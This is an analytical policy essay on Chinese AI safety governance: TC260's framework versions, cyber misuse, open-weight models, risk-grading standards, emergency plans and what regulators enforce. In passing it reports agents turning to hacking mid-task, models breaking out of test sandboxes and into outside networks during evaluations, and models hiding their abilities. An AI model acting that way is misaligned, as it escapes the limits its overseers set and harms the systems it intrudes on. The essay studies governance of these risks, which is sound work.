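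Chinese scholars have also written about the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of six essays on the subject, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. One essay is about whether China and the United States can curb such misuse. The two countries can probably discuss this topic more easily than chips, because neither gains if a terrorist group acquires a pathogen.

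### Cyberattack

Version 1.0 describes AI mostly as helping a human attacker with particular steps, such as cracking passwords, writing malicious code or sending phishing emails. By version 3.0, TC260 gives the problem its own heading, "impact on cybersecurity", with three entries, and names cyberattack first among the new risks in the preface.

The first concerns the spread of the ability to carry out cyberattacks. An attacker can now describe a complex operation in everyday language and have AI carry it out. Attackers might also build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. The committee expects attacks to become larger, more persistent and harder to notice. Version 1.0 expressed the same worry about unskilled people and weapons of mass destruction, but the obstacles to a cyberattack are lower because it needs no laboratory or rare materials.

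In its entry on lagging defence, TC260 explains why more of these attacks might succeed. Traditional security software relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks. If AI can change its tactics during an attack, the samples soon go out of date, and TC260 warns of "structural failure". It adds that AI is developing unevenly, which upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. The committee does not say who would gain, but a country or company without access to the best models would be at a disadvantage in both defence and attack.

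The remaining entry covers attacks that an agent starts by itself. While pursuing a legitimate task, the agent breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and carries the attack out. TC260 writes that in severe cases this could cause widespread security incidents without warning. The lack of warning may be a particular problem for security services because they often look for hostile groups and their preparations, and an agent that turns to hacking halfway through an office task involves neither.

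A box in version 3.0 explains how this can happen. Models have become much better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, and people give agents permission to use networks, run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the sandbox and the real-time monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations. According to the box, advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. Some of these cases may also appear in TC260's box on unexpected model behaviour.

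An attack that an agent starts would usually be called loss of control rather than misuse, because the user's goal is legitimate and nobody has ordered a break-in. TC260 nevertheless puts it under application risks, beside attacks ordered by people. This is defensible because the application class also includes careless use, and someone has usually given the agent too much access or too weak a sandbox. The placement could matter for prevention. The threat of prison may deter a hacker but has no effect on an agent, so the agent's developer and operator need an incentive to be careful.

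Some Chinese scientists expect the danger from human attackers to grow quickly. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London in April, where Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other scientists. In a joint statement, they warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical ability could have some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. They also called on countries to work together against the spread of biological misuse. The statement is not a state document, but TC260 described much the same spread of hacking ability five months later.

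### The reaction to American hacking models

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and Anthropic restricted it to a select group of American organisations. The restriction reduced the risk of misuse, but it also kept Chinese banks and power companies from using the model to look for flaws in their own systems. TC260's complaint about uneven development fits this situation well, though the entry names no model or country.

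Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more direct in his September article, which named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. AsiaOne reports that he warned of serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, the networks behind services such as electricity, finance and transport.

Other parts of the government have been slower to focus on hacking. In July a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, adds that it will cover 31 risks and test resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. None of the six dimensions is about helping someone attack a network or make a weapon,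 so a model could score well on most of them and still be very good at hacking. Some of the 31 risks may cover such help, though, and resistance to jailbreaks helps against any kind of misuse.

### Open-weight and closed models

China has strong reasons to favour open release. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". State media present Chinese models as an alternative to a Western "closed" path that leaves AI in the hands of a few companies and nations. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Xinhua also celebrates the release of Kimi K3, which at the end of July ranked third in overall intelligence, behind two closed American models.

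Open release also has commercial advantages. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that it helps Chinese startups attract investment and talent, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. It also suits companies short of chips, because they do not have to serve every user themselves.

In version 2.0, TC260 warned that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer regard this warning as part of the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Version 3.0 goes further. Its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms covers removable safeguards and copies that the developer cannot repair. For example, if someone finds in October that a model released in July gives good advice on attacking power grids, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one.

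Open release also undermines some of the framework's measures against weapons. A developer cannot trace the end use of a model that runs on someone else's computer, or switch off a feature there. Excluding dangerous data from training still has some effect, because the downloaded model lacks that knowledge. But a user with the right documents can train the model further on them or let it look things up in them. As China relies more on open release, the measures developers take before release become more important.

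In the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit, impossible for users to adjust, and poor at telling one situation from another. The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates how safeguards that block discussion of an attack can hinder the people investigating it. According to AsiaOne, the platform turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

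These are fair criticisms, and they suit a government whose companies mostly release open models while their main American rivals do not. But the two sets of faults do not matter equally for large-scale harm, because a closed model's maker can block an abusive customer or repair a safeguard overnight, while an open-weight model's maker can do neither. Outsiders can, however, test an open model much more thoroughly, and Chinese standards envisage evaluation bodies and security researchers doing so. TC260 lists the faults of both kinds of model without saying which are worse.

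A CCTV News interviewer said that version 3.0 also sets "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models and explicitly prohibits certain conduct. The framework is not binding, so no one has to follow these prohibitions until a regulator adopts them. They also apply to users, and dishonest users are the least likely to obey. A rule for developers, such as requiring a test for dangerous abilities before they release a model's weights, would be easier to enforce because China has far fewer developers than users.

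### Why Beijing has not restricted open weights

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing model weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That seems right, though officials may also not have agreed on a policy. Webster describes the tension between openness and control as unresolved. He notes that Xi's line about openness came under the first of the speech's four points, and that the second point was about risk. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models.

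Webster thinks that fear of dissidents using uncensored models is unlikely to trigger a ban. People in China pass several identity checks to get online and communicate on large platforms, so the state could probably trace anyone who used AI to mobilise a crowd. The best models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster considers cyber threats to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. A joint analysis by the American and British governments found that recent top Chinese models still lagged significantly in offensive cyber ability, which may help explain why Chinese officials have not acted.

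That explanation will no longer hold if the models keep improving. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that as open-weight models come close to posing the same cyber and biosecurity risks as Mythos, China may decide, like the United States, that they are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

In July, Chinese regulators were reportedly already discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). Such limits would not necessarily be a safety measure. Tan presents them as part of a decision about how much knowledge China should share, and limits that applied only abroad would still let a criminal in China use the same models. A requirement to keep dangerous models closed within China too would be much clearer evidence that officials fear misuse.

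### "Catastrophic risks" and "human survival and development"

In its general aims, version 3.0 calls for active study of commonly agreed rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI. TC260 does not define the term there or set a threshold of deaths or damage. The phrase could cover an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack that cuts off power to several provinces, or AI that escapes human control.

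The phrase "human survival and development" has moved from the principle on loss of control to the first principle, where its place beside national security and the public interest gives it a broader meaning. It would now cover a pandemic that terrorists started with help from a chatbot that followed their instructions as clearly as it would cover an AI system that escaped human control.

Neither phrase creates a legal duty, because the framework is not binding. In the sentence on catastrophic risks, TC260 calls for study, and since the rules are to rest on consensus, China would need other countries or institutions to agree. TC260 names the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization as one platform for cooperation on AI governance, but it sets no date and assigns nobody to draft the rules. In the sentence on human survival, TC260 calls for action but does not say who should act or at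 what point.

The wording on human survival is also milder. Version 2.0 called for strict prevention of uncontrolled risks that could threaten humanity, while version 3.0 calls for timely measures against them. This may only be because the wording moved to a different principle, in which TC260 had already promised "timely measures" in 2024, before that principle covered human survival.

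## How severity is graded and what emergency plans exist

Classifying a risk means identifying what kind of danger it is, and grading it means judging how bad it could be. TC260's framework puts a leak of medical records in the same class as a leak of cinema bookings, but the medical leak could do more harm and calls for stricter regulation. Version 1.0 of the framework barely touched on grading, and version 2.0 set out principles for it. In July 2026, TC260 released a draft national standard that would turn those principles into a procedure.

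### The grading principles

Version 1.0 contained only the concept of grading AI systems, according to SESEC. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed grading risks by three factors: the setting in which an application works, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The setting affects how much harm an error does, intelligence affects how much a system can do before anyone notices a problem, and scale affects how many people an error reaches. SESEC translates the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

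The grading scheme was a cautious start. The CAC's notice on version 2.0 mentioned only "exploring risk grading methods", in Geopolitechs' translation, and Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 asked the regulators of each sector to adapt it. That makes sense, because a health regulator knows more than a cybersecurity committee about the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, but "major" could then come to mean different things in banks and hospitals.

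Version 3.0 still includes the grading principles, as a three-page appendix in the Chinese text. The three factors also appear in the second governance principle, where TC260 says measures should be based on the grade. The Chinese sentence ends its list with a word for "and so on", so regulators may add other factors. The sentence does not explain how to combine the factors when they suggest different grades, as they do for a very capable system with ten users.

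### The draft standard of July 2026

TC260 released the draft on 15 July 2026, ten months after inviting organisations to help write it. The draft, *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application Security*, is meant for developers and operators of AI applications.

The procedure has two stages, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). In the first, a company describes its application's sector, its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and its capability and autonomy. This description helps the company identify the relevant types of risk. An appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

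In the second stage, the company assesses how likely the risks are and how severe their effects would be, the same two factors British officials use in their national risk register. It then assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The overall grade is the highest level that applies.

Chinese officials already know the names of the top four grades, because the country's emergency response law uses them for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. The AI scale has a fifth grade, "low", below these. The shared names could make it easier to connect AI grades to emergency plans, but they could also mislead, because officials grade a flood mostly by the damage it is doing, while a company grades an AI application by its potential damage.

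The draft also replaces one of the framework's three factors, the scale of use, with the type of task. Scale probably still counts, since an error that reaches a million people is more severe than one that reaches ten. But the change seems useful, because whether a system drafts a letter or operates a valve often matters more than how many people use it.

The strictest-level rule stops a company from hiding one grave risk behind several trivial ones. But it gives the company no credit for reducing lesser risks, so an application with one major risk and four relatively serious ones keeps the same grade even if the company fixes all four. Many applications could also end up in the upper levels, which would make the grade less useful to a regulator with few inspectors.

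A grade has practical effect only if duties come with it. The draft sets out a method for grading, so the duties would most naturally come from sector rules, which TC260 has begun work on. It published general principles for the security of AI applications in January 2026 and an ethics guide in May, and in July it called for participants to draft documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting. A hospital may therefore have a grade well before the duties attached to it are set.

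The standard is still a draft, and it is unclear when the consultation on it ends. Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* give the end date as 13 September 2027. China Briefing calls the fourteen-month period unusually long and suggests that the committee expects many comments from industry. But the year may be a mistake, because the usual consultation period for a Chinese national standard is sixty days, and sixty days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026.

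### A hospital triage agent and an entertainment chatbot

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that asks arriving patients about their symptoms, reads their records and ranks who should see a doctor first. The sector is healthcare. The task is decision support if a nurse confirms each ranking, and closer to autonomous control if the agent manages the queue itself. The agent uses tools and acts with some independence, so its capability is fairly high.

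The other application is a chatbot that plays a fictional detective. Its sector is entertainment, its task is generating content, and it has no access to anything outside the conversation.

For each application, the assessor judges the probability and severity of risk in each of the five areas. The levels in this table are illustrative, and a real assessor would need test results and incident records to support them.

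| Area of risk | Triage agent | Entertainment chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker uses the agent's access to enter the hospital network: relatively serious | An attacker takes the service offline: low |
| Information | Patient records leak: relatively serious | Intimate conversations leak: relatively serious |
| Physical world | A patient with a heart attack waits too long and dies: major | Hardly any direct effect: low |
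| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses stop questioning the ranking: general | Lonely users come to depend on the character: relatively serious |
| Ethics | The agent underrates pain in some groups of patients: relatively serious | The character repeats stereotypes: general |
| **Overall grade** | **Major** | **Relatively serious** |

The triage agent's grade depends entirely on the risk that it delays treatment for a heart attack. If a nurse checks every ranking, a death is just as severe but less probable, and the grade might fall by a level. If every hospital in a province uses the same agent, one faulty update could delay care for thousands of patients in a morning, and the grade might rise to the top level.

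The chatbot's grade is less obvious. Its setting suggests a low grade, and it can't injure anyone directly, but the strictest-level rule means the leaks and the emotional dependence must also be considered. The number of users and their ages matter too, because the same grade would be hard to defend for a service with two thousand adult subscribers and perhaps too lenient for one with fifty million teenagers.

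Both results depend on judgement, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether dependence on a chatbot is "general" or "relatively serious". The company that makes the first assessment also has an interest in the lower rating. Li Yangchun of the China Cyberspace Research Institute told CCTV News that tests should change with the technology and suit the particular use. That would help when an agent gains new tools after its first assessment.

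### A powerful model used only inside a laboratory

Suppose a company has trained a model that is better at hacking than any model on sale, and only forty of its own researchers can use it. Of the framework's three factors, only the level of intelligence points to a high grade. The scale of use is tiny and the setting involves no patients, passengers or customers, so the other two factors point to a low one.

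This danger is not hypothetical, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

The draft standard handles the case better than the three factors do, but not reliably. If the assessor thinks of an escape and judges its effects to be extremely severe, the strictest-level rule can produce a high grade even if few people use the model. But nothing about the model's setting or number of users would prompt the assessor to think of an escape. The company could also argue that an unreleased model is not an "application" and needs no grade. This argument is weaker if the researchers use the model to write code for the company's own systems, because the model is then being used in a real business.

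The framework partly addresses risks that exist before a model's release. TC260 lists unauthorised behaviour as an inherent risk of models, so the risk is present before release. The third governance principle is to prevent risks throughout research and application and to make model developers' responsibilities clear. The first of the four sets of safety guidelines in version 3.0 covers research and development. According to Geopolitechs, the equivalent guidelines in version 2.0 included a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

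The framework therefore covers work in the laboratory, but TC260 arranges these guidelines by stage of development, not by grade. A developer of a small translation model is at the same stage as a developer of an expert hacking model. Registering AI systems above a certain capability threshold, an idea from version 1.0, would separate them better. Regulators could apply such a threshold during training or internal testing, before the model has users.

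### Chinese methods that score severity and likelihood

Jia and colleagues scored the risks of language models with a modified version of DREAD and published their calculations, so outsiders can check them. They collected 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024, including 143 Chinese and 210 American cases. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, filled in a standard card for each case, and three human experts reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. In a comparison on 100 cases, this procedure raised agreement between labels from 0.74 with human annotation alone to 0.89, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

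Each risk receives five marks from 1 to 9. They cover the damage it could do, how reliably it can recur, how easily someone can trigger or exploit it, how many users it affects and how easily someone can discover it. Experts compared these factors in pairs to set the weights:

- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

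A matrix then converts the two results into high, medium or low risk.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on an AI search engine that answered ten questions about each of the fifty most commonly prescribed drugs. 54 percent of the answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 percent could lead to serious harm or death. The team scored damage and affected users at 9 each, which gives an impact of 9. They scored reproducibility at 7, exploitability at 8 and discoverability at 6, which gives a likelihood of 7.2. The matrix classifies this combination as high risk.

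Unlike a label such as "major", the marks show what the team thought and where another expert might disagree. Discoverability is the least convincing factor. The paper treats hidden attacks, such as poisoned training data, as especially dangerous because they are hard to detect, but its formula gives a lower likelihood to risks that are hard to discover. The factor's low weight limits the effect on the result. Still, discoverability seems to combine how easily an attacker finds a flaw with how easily a victim notices it, and only the first should make an attack more likely.

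The formula also underrates the laboratory model, because it counts the people who use the model but not those it might harm after an escape. The model scores the maximum of 9 for damage and the minimum of 1 for affected users, which gives it an impact of 5.8, compared with 9 for the drug search engine.

Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of the scale. They argue that specialists should assess such risks separately, because their probability is very low, their effects would be enormous and both are deeply uncertain. This is better than inventing a number. But they justify the three-level scale partly by saying that language models still run in controlled environments, where their behaviour and reach are predictable. The incidents of summer 2026 have made that assumption much weaker.

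TC260's official draft grades a whole application by its worst risk, whereas Jia and colleagues score individual risks and let a high mark on one factor offset a low mark on another. Their method is more useful to a hospital choosing which flaw to repair first, while the official one is more useful to a regulator deciding which hospitals to inspect.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, sets governance priorities by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. In a November 2025 report, described by Concordia AI, it gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely and the technology is mature but the harm is fairly low. It gives medium-to-low priority to loss of control because, although the possible harm is very severe, near-term likelihood and technological maturity are low.

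CAICT partly counts the same fact twice in these last two variables, because an accident with a technology that does not exist yet is unlikely in the near term. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, which reduces the practical effect of the low rank.

CAICT has also graded models directly. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. A developer could run the same tests on a model that is still in the laboratory and has no users.

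In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began to organise a state safety benchmark, which could provide more evidence of this kind. According to Chen, the centre argues that existing frameworks are inadequate for safety governance and that industry needs a standard testing platform. It plans to combine automated stress tests, including large numbers of unusual inputs, with human oversight. The centre announced the project two days before TC260 released its draft. The benchmark and the draft could complement each other, since an assessor needs test results to estimate how probable a failure is, but they come from different parts of the government and their lists of risks may not match.

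### What the emergency plans cover

Companies are supposed to grade the risk of an AI application before anything goes wrong, and emergency plans assign the people and powers to respond when something does. Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Xi's repeated calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response on AI follow the same pattern.

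In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised national emergency response plan that lists AI security as a danger to prepare for. This made AI part of ordinary emergency administration two months before the Politburo's study session on the technology. The plan covers many kinds of emergency, including earthquakes and epidemics, and leaves the details to more specialised plans. It is evidence that the leadership expects AI emergencies, but weaker evidence that anyone has rehearsed a response.

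In 2025, TC260 issued a non-binding practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services. The guide is written for service providers, so it is better suited to a chatbot that leaks conversations than to a model that escapes during research.

Version 3.0 of the framework also puts companies first. CCTV News reports that companies should improve their internal management and emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the broadcaster that industry bodies could pass incident notices and other useful knowledge to users and security firms. Sharing this information may be the fastest way to prevent a common flaw from causing a second accident.

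If the triage agent began to misjudge heart attacks after an update, the hospital would probably act first, by handing triage back to its nurses. The supplier would withdraw the update and warn other hospitals. If an attacker had caused the fault, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, would be an obvious source of help, while the health authorities would deal with the patients.

It is less clear who would lead the response to a large problem. Chinese emergency management assigns responsibility largely by territory, with county governments in charge of small emergencies and provincial governments in charge of the gravest. This works for a local disaster such as a flood, but a faulty model may have users in every province and run on computers in several, so a central body would have to take over early. The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security could each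 make a case for leading. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre told CCTV News that coordination was still too weak on risks that span fields such as data security and personal information. He was speaking of routine compliance, but a crisis would be harder to coordinate.

### Gaps in prevention and the power to stop

James Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine this system in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They find that Chinese authorities are extending the four phases to advanced AI, but that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. These two phases matter most in a catastrophe, because even a good response may come too late.

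Zhang and colleagues propose borrowing from frontier safety policies, which several leading AI companies outside China have adopted. Under such a policy, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides in advance which safeguards each level of ability requires. For example, if a model could give real help with a biological weapon, the developer might have to protect its parameters against theft and delay its release. Zhang and colleagues argue that this approach closely fits the prevention and warning phases of the Chinese system, so officials would not need to create a separate system.

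The proposal would also cover much of the laboratory case, since its trigger is a model's capabilities rather than its number of users. Testing would have to begin during development, because a test just before release comes too late for a model that escapes in the laboratory. The tests would also have to work on models that hide their abilities, which TC260 lists among its current concerns. Someone other than the developer would need to check the results, or commercial pressure could weaken the thresholds when they were needed.

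Concordia AI reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He calls this a "safety valve" and wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse.

The Chinese state can probably stop a company without a new law, since few firms would ignore an instruction from the CAC. But informal power works badly when officials must act quickly and are unsure who may use it or on what evidence. A law could settle both questions beforehand and, at least on paper, protect companies from being shut down for unrelated political reasons. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now, so his proposal may have to wait.

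Weng Chunlu of the Central Party School compares a possible AI disaster with Chernobyl. Weng proposes rules to make algorithms, data flows and interactions between people and machines more transparent, partly because responsibility is so difficult to establish after an accident. If the triage agent were involved in an accident, investigators would need to know what the patient had told it, which records it had read and whether a nurse had overruled it. Without logs of these details, the hospital might restart the agent with the same fault.

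A domestic plan would not be enough if the dangerous model were abroad. A report for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the CAC, proposes international emergency protocols that countries could activate when they identify a catastrophic risk. According to Concordia AI, the measures would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Experts wrote the report, and the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not address AI safety. No government has committed to suspending an experiment in response to another country's warning.

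## Which AI risks the Chinese state puts first

China has a draft method for grading AI applications and the beginnings of emergency plans, but neither ranks the kinds of danger for the country as a whole. Any such ranking depends partly on which evidence one chooses to count.

### Three meanings of priority

A risk can be a priority because leaders talk about it, because official guidance emphasizes it, or because the law requires companies to act on it and regulators punish those that don't. These measures can produce different rankings. Xi spoke about loss of control in July 2026, and TC260 has made preventing it a governing principle, but companies do not have to test for it before they offer a chatbot to the public. That same summer, regulators acted against social media accounts that had used AI to rewrite classic novels with grotesque plots, a problem that a head of state is unlikely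 to discuss.

Official statements can mislead about the state's priorities because governments have many reasons to mention a risk. In November 2025 the central government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have mentioned the chemical risks simply to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The omission of AI-designed viruses probably does not mean that Beijing is unconcerned about them.

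### The argument from binding rules

Law and enforcement look like firmer evidence. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, while data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a supplementary role. The argument that many readers will draw from this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a state compels companies to do, and punishes them for not doing, shows what it cares about most.
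2. China's binding AI rules and their enforcement mainly concern content, labelling, data and consumer protection.
3. Therefore the Chinese state ranks political and social control above loss of control over AI.

The argument for the first premise is that compulsion burdens both officials and companies. A government that accepts this burden for one risk but not for another gives evidence of its priorities that a speech cannot give.

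But the premises don't fully support the conclusion. A rule against voice-cloning fraud is a content rule, yet it protects pensioners more than the Party. The evidence must therefore also show what kind of content the rules cover.

### The test before launch

The main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and other agencies issued in 2023. Article 17 calls for a security assessment. According to SESEC, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set the standard for that assessment. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

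The catalogue entry for the national standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as recommended, not mandatory. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. But in practice a company can't easily ignore the standard, because it supports the filing procedure that public services go through. Under the 2024 requirements, a company that files has to submit an assessment report, and if it did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality have to sign it.

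The choice of which services to test strongly supports the argument, because a regulator mainly worried about dangerous capabilities would have chosen differently. The standard is primarily for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", and it defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. It clearly covers a weak chatbot with a million users, but a model that is excellent at hacking and available only to its developer's staff falls outside the definition.

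### The 31 tested risks

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Companies must build a bank of test questions covering all 31, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering the first two groups of risks.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords for each | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 |
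| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | None set | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | None set | 20 |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control | 0 | – | – |

By this count, 29 of the risks are kinds of illegal or harmful content, although a few of the commercial entries describe a company's conduct more than its chatbot's words. The other two concern the quality of answers in fields such as medicine and finance, and the list includes no dangerous capabilities.

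Some of the 31 risks might cover dangerous capabilities indirectly. The core values group includes the promotion of terrorism and "other content prohibited by laws", and a recipe for a nerve agent could fall under either. But a company can test for both using questions about extremist slogans and illegal gambling, without learning whether its model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The coding models that gave non-experts working attack code in CAICT's tests could still do well on the 31 risks.

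The pass mark also suits ordinary content risks better than catastrophic ones. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, so a company that samples 1,000 answers can pass with 100 that contain them. That may be reasonable for rude or biased replies, but it would be unacceptable for instructions on spreading a pathogen.

The list gives more mixed support to the claim that political control comes first. Only three entries are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's security, interests or image, and encouraging separatism or undermining social stability. Discrimination has more entries than the whole core values group. But the three political entries are listed first, and each requires twice as many keywords as a form of discrimination.

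The test also requires companies to have at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The questions it should not refuse must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Under TC260's 2024 requirements, a model could decline no more than 5 percent of the questions sampled from this second set. A company therefore cannot comply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese politics. The chatbot has to discuss politics without saying anything forbidden, which is much harder and more expensive to arrange.

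TC260 was aware of the larger dangers. In the general provisions of its 2024 document, it told providers to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks. The 2025 national standard has no chapter of general provisions and seems to omit the warning too.

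### Labels, courts and the Cybersecurity Law

The labelling rules of September 2025 also concern content, but they serve several purposes. A label on a synthetic video can expose a political rumour, a fake advertisement or a fraudster's imitation of someone's son. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates an article from Guangming Daily in which the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng uses fraud to illustrate the harm done by face-swapping and voice cloning. Zou also reports that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, including rules for cases about both techniques. Courts that decide such disputes are protecting people's faces, voices and money, and it would be hard to call this political control.

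The amended Cybersecurity Law has higher legal authority than all of these rules, but it gives less indication of which risks come first. The first paragraph of Article 20, its new article on AI, does not single out any risk or give companies any specific duty. Zou reads it as treating AI as a field subject to regulation, but not simply as a danger to contain. So the claim that binding rules are mainly about content is true of the administrative measures and the standards behind them, but much less true of the statute.

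### What regulators punished in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua reported the results of the first phase in July and those of the second in September.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models that had not completed filing, weak safety filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors, fake accounts |
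| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

After the second phase, the CAC published examples of seven kinds of offence. They were vulgar rewritings of classics such as *Journey to the West*, invented disasters and other false news, faked images of celebrities, violent or lewd material, disturbing cartoons for children, AI-run accounts that posed as real people, and chatbot characters with pornographic content. None involved weapons, hacking or an agent that escaped its operator's control.

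None of the published cases was openly political either. The CAC may prefer not to advertise political censorship, which platforms carry out every day without a campaign, or this campaign may really have been about fraud, children and the quality of online content. The published cases fit the second explanation better, but the CAC chose which cases to publish, so they can't rule out the first. They are good evidence that the state puts effort into social order, but weak evidence about political control.

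The totals also exaggerate the gap between content risks and other risks, because every case counts equally, however serious it is. A platform can delete a million videos with a filter, while an AI agent that escaped human control would count as a single case.

Part of the first phase dealt with the security of the technology itself. Regulators targeted data poisoning and had nine open-source datasets taken down. The CAC's notice also listed examples of companies' actions, including MiniMax's blocking of attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI. Regulators are therefore aware of cyber misuse, though it got one clause in a long notice.

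### Whether the law lags behind official concern

The most serious objection to the argument is that laws tend to follow harms. People had been making fake celebrity videos with AI for years before the campaign. The best-known cases of agents breaking into outside systems date from the summer of 2026 and involved American models, so rules written in 2023 could not have been a response to them.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a related explanation in a July 2026 forum held by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers saw foundation model safety as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, official language on safety has become more forward-looking. If she is right, the older rules reflect both how weak Chinese models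 were and what officials valued.

But the Chinese state sometimes acts before harm occurs. It regulated generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, before any chatbot had caused political unrest in China. TC260 had also described the danger of deceptive and self-replicating AI by February 2024, so these warnings were available when the 2025 standard was drafted. The 2025 standard has essentially the same list of 31 risks as the February 2024 document, even though TC260 had since published version 1.0 of the framework, which has entries on weapons and on AI that seizes control.

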